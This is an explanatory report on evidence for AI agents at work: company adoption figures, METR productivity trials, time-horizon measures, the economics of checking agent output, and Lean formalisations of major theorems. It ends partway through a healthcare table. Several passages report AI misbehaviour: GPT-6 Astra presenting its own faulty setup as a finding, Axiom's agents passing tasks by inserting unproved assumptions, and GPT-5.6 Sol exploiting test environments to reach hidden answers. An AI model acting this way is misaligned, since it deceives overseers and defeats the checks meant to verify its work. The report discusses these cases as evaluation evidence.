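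In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had led to lower quality. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It also kept using the assistant, and said in its results for the third quarter of 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff.

All of these figures come from Klarna. "The work of 700 staff" converts a number of chats into jobs, so its accuracy depends on how hard the chats were. If the assistant took the simple questions and left the difficult ones to people, the conversion exaggerates how much labour it replaced. Klarna's accounts also lack a quality measure that outsiders could use to compare service before and after the change.

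The episode makes Klarna a mixed case on how hard it would be to remove an AI agent. The company could add people when service suffered, so it could still handle some requests without the assistant. But replacing the assistant altogether would apparently mean finding several hundred people to do its work.

DBS (2026) announced in July that its expanded customer assistants would bring agentic features to more than 10 million customers in Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan. It expected over a million chats a month. Even if every chat came from a different customer, a million chats would involve only about one in ten customers each month. The chats also include ordinary questions, which a chatbot could answer without taking action. The assistant for business customers in Singapore had gained the ability to complete simple banking tasks only days before the announcement, so the figures mostly describe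 the bank's customer base and plans rather than actual use of agents.

A company may have to improve its data before it can deploy even a good agent. Lorica reports that the English football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years consolidating customer records and replacing old systems before it launched an agent to answer fans. The club would keep those improvements if it dropped the agent, so the money it spent on them shouldn't count as a cost of removal.

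### Google DeepMind's code

AI companies also report on their own use of agents. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Decrypt reported the statement in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

The first figure is a share of code, and the second is a share of changes. If an agent writes 480 lines of a 500-line change and an engineer writes the other 20, AI has written 96% of the code, but the change still counts toward the 88%. Reporting only the first figure would make the engineer seem almost unnecessary.

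What the 88% means depends on the definition of "steer". In the auth.ts example, the user gives one instruction and the agent does the rest. If that counts as steering, the 88% could include many changes that took a person a few seconds; otherwise, people are doing much more of the work. The remaining 12% is just as hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of changes it includes, since an agent might need no help to update a version number but a lot of help to redesign a training system.

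The statement is still useful because it comes from a laboratory with strong models, skilled staff and strong reasons to use agents. If people there still take part in nearly nine in ten changes, other companies probably need them too. The statement is also somewhat more credible than a claim of full automation would be, because it complicates Google's sales pitch. But outsiders can't check the count, and Google's figures cover software that its own engineers know well.

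### Consumer agents

Personal agents have spread quickly, at least by number of accounts. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its Muse agent in a month and a half. That is nearly 3% of the two countries' population.

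Zuckerberg's figure counts accounts, and a person can open one out of passing curiosity. Meta can also advertise a new product to an enormous audience. The number of people who gave Muse a task in the past week would be much more informative, as would the share of tasks it completed without the user stepping in.

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. Fortune reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI launched them in September for people on more expensive plans and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. The wider release lets more people use Dots, but a subscriber may never connect an email account, or may connect one and never let the agent send anything.

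Purchases and emails are harder to undo than a draft credit memo, and a consumer has no engineer or risk manager to review them. The most useful evidence would therefore be how often users approve each action and how often they have to cancel an order or apologise for a message. Both products are only about three months old, so few people can have come to depend on them.

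## Controlled tests of agents on real work

A company that gives its staff an agent rarely has them do the same work without it, so it can only estimate how much time the agent saved. Researchers can measure the difference by randomly choosing who uses AI on which task. They can also give an agent a job that a professional has already finished and compare the two results.

### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

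METR, which evaluates AI models, ran the best-known randomised trial in early 2025. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

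The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Willison notes that AI slowed down three quarters of the developers and sped up the rest.

The developers already knew their projects well, so AI had less to add. The projects were also large, averaging over 1.1 million lines of code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. Willison suspects that they were also still learning the tool, since 56% had never used Cursor and the one person with more than 50 hours of practice got faster. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, replied that earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience. He added that heavy users of AI may get worse at working without it, which would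 make AI look more helpful in a trial even if the AI had not improved.

The 19% figure comes from tests of tools that are now well over a year old. Still, the developers' own estimates were wrong about even the direction of the effect, which gives some reason to doubt the 80% of McKinsey's respondents who said AI had made them more productive.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

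| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) warns against posts that present the 18% as an established productivity boost.

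METR calls its new data unreliable, mainly because developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

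A simple example shows how this biases the result. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so it saves 23% overall. If the developer submits all 60 of the first kind but only ten of the second, the trial will find a saving of

(60 × 5 + 10 × 50) ÷ 70 = 11%.

That would be correct for the submitted tasks but only about half the real effect.

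TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this bias in the published data. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half of the work was missing and deliberately choosing values that favour a large effect. This estimate is rough because nobody knows how much time AI would have saved on tasks that developers never submitted.

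METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but the trial is very weak evidence of how much more. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

#### Refusal as evidence of reliance

METR offered to pay developers for work on tasks of their own choosing, and some turned the offer down rather than do half of the work without AI. These refusals made the estimate unreliable, but they are useful evidence on the third test of infrastructure, how hard it is to remove, and usage records offer no comparable evidence.

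Bowley reads the refusals as a sign that developers have come to rely on AI. I̶t̶ is a reasonable reading, with some limits.

One participant compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. By that comparison, losing AI would make work slow and unpleasant but not impossible, at least until skills fade in the way Rush described. The refusals also reflect what developers expect from AI, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be wrong. But people can depend on a tool even if it saves them less time than they think. The evidence that whole organisations depend on AI is weaker, because a developer can dislike working by hand without their company having planned its releases around agents.

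### A trial in which everyone had AI

One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI and vary the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a METR pilot published on 30 November 2026, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further.

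People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Nobody was asked to work without AI, so nobody had that reason to refuse to take part. However, this design measures the gain from one model to another, not the gain over having no AI. The pilot also used a single task with an easily measured result, the script's running time. A better model might help less with work whose quality is harder to measure.

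### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests how well agents do a whole job without a human partner. Agents receive 240 freelance projects across 23 fields, all of which professionals have already completed for pay. The score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the agent's result to be at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting. On 240 projects, the number of acceptable results would rise from six to about 99. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, so the choice of model makes a large difference.

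This is some of the best evidence that agents can now do complete jobs outside programming, because clients had paid for the work. Even so, Fable 5.2's results were substandard on nearly six in ten of these projects. The score also leaves out the time needed to check which results are good. Freelance projects may suit agents better than most office work, since a freelancer usually gets a written brief and delivers a finished product, while an employee often has to work out what the job is.

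### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had criteria based on what Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

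A month later, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested in that round met the employee standard on any task.

An agent can average 82% without producing any acceptable work, because the average measures the share of criteria met, not the share of tasks finished. If there are ten tasks with ten criteria each, an agent that meets eight criteria on every task scores 80% but finishes none of them to the required standard. An agent that does eight tasks perfectly and fails the other two completely also scores 80%.

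Some of the mistakes were hard to spot from the finished work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text budget, so 22% of runs produced no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer who read only the conclusions could easily believe them. Other faults were obvious, such as a chart from Fable 5.1 with far too much information. In the November round, models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution in using one model to check another's work.

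Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why no model passed any of them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks once agents can do them, scores on the remaining tasks will understate how much of Epoch's work agents can handle.

Results also depend on the standard required. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but not an employee's. The Remote Labor Index compares agents with freelancers, who, like contractors, tend to know less about a client than its own staff do. This difference in standards probably explains part of the gap between 41.3% on one test and no passes on the other.

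### How long a task agents can complete

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, expresses an agent's ability in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

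If t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

If h is eight hours and b is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, an 80% chance for a two-hour task and a 20% chance for a 32-hour task. For someone who needs 80% reliability, the agent's horizon is therefore two hours.

METR's time horizon measures hours of human work, unlike the session lengths in Anthropic's usage records. METR times people who are new to the project, as a new hire or freelancer would be. Someone who knew the code well might be much faster.

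#### The latest value

In the original paper, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval was wide because the test contained few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them.

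METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to The Information, as cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that AI models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

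The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

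#### Work that software can't score

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. The November update tested models' judgement directly by asking them to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

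Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's, at 80% success. The comparison uses data that the two companies published. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

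The direction of Naam's result is more convincing than its size. The long horizons in the comparison were converted from a different capability index, not measured by METR. Requests inside a company may also be vague, or impossible for anyone to complete, which would shorten the internal horizon. Still, a company that expects a week of unsupervised work from an agent because of METR's chart will probably be disappointed.

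### Why an unreliable agent can still save money

A success rate of 50%, or even 41.3%, can be high enough for a business to use an agent if someone can easily find the failures.

Suppose a company pays a person $500 to do a job. It could let an agent try first, at a cost of $10, and pay someone $75 to check the result. If the work is good, the company uses it. If not, the person does the job from scratch for $500. Let H be the human cost, A the agent's cost, V the cost of verification and p the agent's success rate. The average cost per job is

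A + V + (1 − p) × H.

Using the agent is cheaper when this is less than H, which means that p has to be greater than

(A + V) ÷ H = (10 + 75) ÷ 500 = 17%.

The agent can therefore fail more than four times in five and still save the company money.

| Success rate | Average cost per job | Compared with $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $572.50 | $72.50 more |
| 17% | $500.00 | The same |
| 21% | $480.00 | $20.00 less |
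| 41.3% | $378.50 | $121.50 less |
| 90% | $135.00 | $365.00 less |

The rates of 2.5%, 21% and 41.3% are the Remote Labor Index scores. The prices are made up, and real projects vary widely, but the example shows how agents can go from a waste of money to worth buying within about a year while still failing most of the time. The $75 for checking is 15% of the human cost. For comparison, developers in METR's first trial spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, though that figure covered small suggestions as well as finished jobs.

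A company can beat an agent's average success rate by learning which tasks suit it. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Avoiding the tasks it always fails would raise the success rate and save the cost of checking those attempts.

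A failed draft still saves the company money if a person can repair it for less than H − A − V, or $415 in this example. An agent could therefore be useful at Epoch without passing a single task. But repairs can be expensive, because the person has to understand the agent's work before fixing it, and sometimes starting again is quicker.

### What undetected failures cost

The 17% threshold assumes that the check catches every failure, that the checker never rejects good work, and that the person who would otherwise do the job makes no mistakes. The first assumption matters most when errors are expensive.

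Suppose the check catches a share d of the failures, and each one it misses causes a loss of L. The average cost becomes

A + V + (1 − p) × (d × H + (1 − d) × L).

With the same prices as before, the success rate at which the agent starts to save money is now:

| Share of failures caught | Each missed failure costs $5,000 | Each missed failure costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 17% |
| 99% | 24% | 40% |
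| 90% | 56% | 83% |

A check that misses one failure in ten can therefore make an otherwise cheaper agent cost more than a person. The agent with a 41.3% success rate fails about 59 of every 100 jobs, and about six of those failures get past the check. If each missed failure costs $5,000, the average cost per job is $643, compared with $500 for a person.

The company may not notice, because a missed failure looks like a success until the loss appears. Until then, its accounts show an average cost of $349 per job, less than the $378.50 it would pay with a perfect check, because nobody has redone the bad work. A company that judges an agent by its first few months of savings could reward poor checking. The loss may also fall on a customer or a patient and never appear in the company's accounts.

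Agents can also pass a check without doing the work. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment to get information about hidden tests or the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these cheating attempts. A check that works well on honest mistakes may catch far fewer failures when the agent tries to get around it.

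### Why tested code comes first

The cost of checking an agent's output varies much more between kinds of work than the cost of running the agent. The next table varies only the checking cost, keeping H at $500, A at $10 and the success rate at 41.3%, and assuming that the check catches every failure.

| How the company checks the work | Cost of checking | Success rate needed | Average cost per job |
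|---|---|---|---|
| Runs automatic tests | $5 | 3% | $308.50 |
| Pays for a short expert review | $75 | 17% | $378.50 |
| Pays an expert to redo much of the analysis | $300 | 62% | $603.50 |

The same agent saves money in the first two cases and loses it in the third. Cheaper models would barely change this. If the agent's cost fell from $10 to $1, the threshold for the work that needs $300 of checking would drop only from 62% to about 60%.

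Programmers often already have tests, as in the auth.ts example, so a first check of an agent's work takes almost no effort. The insurance-approval team had no such tests and still needs expert review. Because of this difference, software would lead in adopting agents even if agents were equally good at both jobs.

Agents are probably better at software because developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easier when software can score each attempt automatically. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Automatic checks therefore make agents more capable and their work easier to verify. Mathematics with computer-checked proofs has the same advantages.

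However, tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so code can pass all of them and still be insecure, hard to maintain or not what the user wanted. For software that other people depend on, an experienced programmer also needs to read the changes, and the time this takes could move such software from the first row of the table to the second or third. Relying on tests alone makes more sense for code that is easy to replace and does little harm when it breaks.

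## Documented results in scientific research

AI agents have produced important results, most clearly in mathematics. They could do this without changing how most scientists work, and there is little evidence that routine research depends on them.

Much of the mathematical work uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A proof written for people skips steps that an expert would find obvious. To formalise it, someone has to write out every step, and a small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks that each one follows from what came before.

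### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer had found a serious gap in an earlier version. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project to formalise a proof in Lean. People expected the work to take years.

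Dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days in August 2026, according to the day-by-day account in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, directed them with occasional instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Anthropic says people wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem.

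But the agents drew on a lot of earlier human work. They followed a version of Wiles's argument rewritten by three mathematicians, built on Mathlib (the main community library of Lean proofs), and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and a related one.

People also had to fix the harness. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng built with three colleagues, according to Columbia University's DAPLab research group (2026).

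Prove2Me keeps a shared map of theorems and separates each statement from its proof. If theorem A follows from B and C, one agent can prove that step while two others work on B and C. This lets dozens of agents work at once, but if C turns out to be false, the work on A may be wasted, so other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, a false lemma got past a reviewer who argued that a particular case was fine. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone used the lemma.

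The agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. They estimated that one step would take "weeks", but it took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof contained the hard part.

The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib. The agents produced about six billion output tokens, which would cost about $150,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million.

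Buzzard said the result "proves Fermat's Last Theorem with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, so the run showed what agents can formalise.

### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

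A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The classification lists all the finite simple groups. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list is complete, over several decades and in roughly 15,000 pages.

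*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, reports that in October 2026 the company's staff directed dozens of agents that formalised the theorem's whole proof in 24 days, in about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

People did more here than in the Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, eight of them marked as mathematical. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives a detailed account in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). Staff began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Agents claimed tasks on GitHub, broke theorems into parts, searched for existing results, wrote proofs and reviewed each other's statements. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles, and engineers kept the system running.

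Two problems needed human intervention. Early on, agents kept finishing tasks by adding unproved assumptions, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on them. Later, on 13 October, dozens of agents worked all day and completed only one milestone task. Staff then split the remaining work into smaller pieces and made agents explain how the pieces would combine into the theorem they needed.

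The agents also found errors in the published proof. Most were minor, but 34 needed real attention. The most serious was in a 1986 argument by John Walter. He had assumed that a certain operation on one family of groups always leads back to the same family, but the agents found a counterexample.

Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the original proof. The key idea for the repair came from a theory Solomon had published in 1976, and the agents then constructed and proved a new theorem to complete it. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that didn't need the new theorem. The agents found the gap and wrote the repair, but they had expert help in choosing it.

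The 24-day figure also excludes some earlier work. About 1.2 million lines, or 3% of the total, came from Qiuzhen-CFSG, an existing formalisation project. A team centred on Tsinghua University, including members of its Qiuzhen College, had spent about seven months formalising four intermediate theorems in the classification. One of them had previously taken 15 people six years to formalise by hand. The team's system stops and refers doubtful points to people, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*.

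The Tsinghua team's paper, *FormaTheoria* (2026), also thanks Lyons and Solomon. Both projects turned to them because few people know the old proof well enough to help when a step in it fails.

### What the proof checker guarantees

Lean guarantees that a theorem, exactly as written, follows from the stated definitions, assumptions and axioms. It can't check whether the written theorem is the one people had in mind.

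Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much an added assumption can matter. In the 1980s Kenneth Ribet proved that the theorem would follow if certain curves had a property called modularity, and Wiles then proved enough of that property to complete the proof. If an agent had added "assume these curves are modular" to its theorem, Lean would have accepted a correct proof that reproduced Ribet's contribution but left out Wiles's.

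Buzzard therefore argues, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that Lean code written by AI is a valuable signal only after some further tests. (Xena is his blog.) Such tests guard against different problems:

- Compiling the code catches steps that don't follow.
- Listing the axioms reveals any that the author has added, and any placeholders left where a proof should be.
- Running a second, independently written checker guards against a bug in Lean, which has had at least one serious bug.
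- Running a comparator confirms that the code proves the intended statement and hasn't redefined its terms.

Anthropic's Fermat proof passed all four. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and its statement matches the one in Mathlib.

The team also had to check that the proofs fit together. Prove2Me checks one theorem at a time, so it could in principle accept a proof of A that relies on B and a proof of B that relies on A. When the platform marked the theorem as proved, a Claude agent told the team that the whole collection still needed to be rechecked, including for circular arguments.

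The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to read because its statement covers 18 infinite families and 26 sporadic groups, each with its own definition. A person has to confirm that those definitions match the groups mathematicians mean, because Lean can't check that.

### New theorems

Agents have also settled open questions. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Самойлова (2026) noted on the Russian science site N+1 in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each.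 Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster method and states that an internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

A month later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge posted the proof on the morning of 20 November with about 17 million lines of Lean. Andrew Sutherland at MIT compiled the code shortly before noon, and a second researcher did so a few hours later. The comparator, which is slower because it can't split its work among several processors, was still running that day, with hours or days to go.

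On the same day, the president of the American Mathematical Society released a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, with a proposed proof of a more general version. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying the manuscript for months.

The fast check shows that the theorem is true but not why. Maksym Radziwill of New York University complained that Alpöge's four-page summary contains "nonsensical statements" and does nothing to explain the result. Claude's attempts at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, has made a similar complaint about new record-breaking elliptic curves, which came with equations but no explanation. Mathematicians may find it hard to build on a result they don't understand, even if they are certain it is correct.

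OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October shows why checking matters at this scale. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Three papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

### Agents in the laboratory

In experimental science, an agent has to wait for physical experiments to finish. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks describe such a case in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). Cell-free protein synthesis uses cell machinery to make proteins without keeping the cells alive. The ingredients are expensive, and nobody can calculate the best mixture in advance.

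GPT-5 proposed mixtures, and software checked that the laboratory could make them. Ginkgo's automated equipment then prepared the mixtures and measured how much protein each produced. GPT-5 used the results to choose the next round. People prepared reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. After more than 36,000 reactions, the best mixture made protein at a 40% lower cost per gram than the previous best published method.

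This is good evidence that a model can choose useful experiments, because the equipment measured the result directly. It is much weaker evidence about biology in general, because the team optimised production of a single test protein, which is easy to measure because it glows. The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from GPT-5's judgement, since a simpler search method might also have found good mixtures in 36,000 tries.

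Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, worked on a less well-defined problem. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked it to find treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed helping certain cells in the retina clear away waste, and suggested drugs that might do so. Human scientists tested the drugs on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next round of tests. The best candidate was ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for glaucoma.

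Ripasudil did improve waste clearance in the cells. Whether it helps patients is a different question, and only clinical trials can answer it.

| Case | What people or machines had to check | Time needed | What the check left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | All 29,511 theorems and how they fit together | About 11 hours to a first verdict, by an agent's forecast | Nothing about whether the theorem is true |
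| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | Hours to compile; an estimate of hours or days for the comparator | Why the theorem is true |
| Cheaper protein production | The output of over 36,000 reactions | Repeated rounds of laboratory work | Whether the mixture works as well for other proteins |
| Robin's drug candidate | The effect of drugs on retinal cells | About two and a half months for the whole project | Whether the drug helps patients, which would take years to test |

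### Why mathematics has gone further

The time it takes to check results probably explains much of the gap. Agents working on a proof can test thousands of steps a day, and a failed attempt uses only computing time, while a failed experiment uses up materials and equipment. Noisy measurements in an experiment can also make a bad idea look good.

A better model also speeds up laboratory work less. If each round of an experiment takes one day to plan and nine days to run, a model that plans instantly would shorten the round from ten days to nine. Only faster machines, or more of them, could shorten the other nine days.

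Mathematicians can also divide a proof into thousands of precise statements, so many agents can work on it in parallel. By contrast, a biologist often needs the result of one experiment to choose a sensible next one. Lean also helps developers train models, as automatic tests do for code.

This advantage applies only to work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that agents doing Epoch AI's own research tasks relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A proof checker would not have caught those faults.

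### Whether routine research depends on agents

Little of the evidence measures how often ordinary scientists use agents. Anthropic's study of research sessions covers only people who already use Claude, so it can't show what share of scientists use it. In Stein's census of agent tools, scientific research and technical analysis accounted for only 3% of downloads. Even at the Advanced Photon Source, where one might expect early adoption, agents were still moving towards production use.

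In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used the frequency of words that language models overuse to estimate that these models had helped with at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. This method doesn't measure how much research agents do, because it counts abstracts that a chatbot only polished and misses studies in which an agent ran the whole analysis but a scientist wrote the abstract alone.

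In mathematics, the evidence about daily work is mostly anecdotal. Buzzard's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026) describes a PhD student who was stuck on a lemma until ChatGPT proved it on the first try, which made the student wonder what the point of the work was. Other mathematicians refuse to use AI at all. Members of the new Association for Human Mathematics promise not to publish AI-generated work, and Scholze has said he will "die on that hill". Mathematicians can evidently still do research without agents. That may become harder if hiring committees and journals start to expect the pace that agents allow, but the anecdotes don't show that they have.

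#### A few successes and the typical laboratory

Striking results are a poor guide to ordinary research because failed attempts rarely get published. If 20 laboratories announced discoveries made with agents, their announcements would look the same whether 40 laboratories had tried (a 50% success rate) or 2,000 had (a 1% success rate).

The laboratories behind the announcements also had unusual resources. Ginkgo had automated equipment that could run tens of thousands of reactions, work that students in many laboratories do by pipette, far more slowly. The Fermat team had an unreleased model and a budget of billions of tokens.

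Mathematicians may be able to close that gap sooner than biologists. In a small experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise another major result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days. Mathematicians would need no new equipment to repeat this, although the researchers probably knew how to direct the agents better than most would.

#### Relying on a proof or on the agent that wrote it

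Mathematicians could soon build a great deal on work that agents have done. In November, Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* introduced a checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Other people and agents can import its theorems directly into their own proofs.

That wouldn't make the agents infrastructure. A checked proof stays valid even if every agent stops working, but a bank that uses agents to draft credit memos needs them for each new loan.

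Lean and Mathlib keep changing, so someone has to update older code to keep it compatible. The Fermat proof alone added 60,475 files on top of the 8,312 in Mathlib, according to Ullrich (2026), and Anthropic acknowledges that the code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. People would struggle to maintain that much machine-written code by hand. If other proofs come to rely on it, mathematicians may need agents to keep it usable, even if they never ask one to prove anything new.

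## Trials and operating records in healthcare and robotics

A failed proof attempt wastes only computing time, but a wrong prescription or a bad turn at a junction can injure someone. Developers in healthcare and robotics therefore often need permission, a trial or a long safety record before a system may act unsupervised. Many of the best-documented systems in these fields are not agents, but they show what is required before a system can work on its own.

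### Four kinds of healthcare deployment

Healthcare systems are easiest to compare by what they may do.

| What the system may do | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
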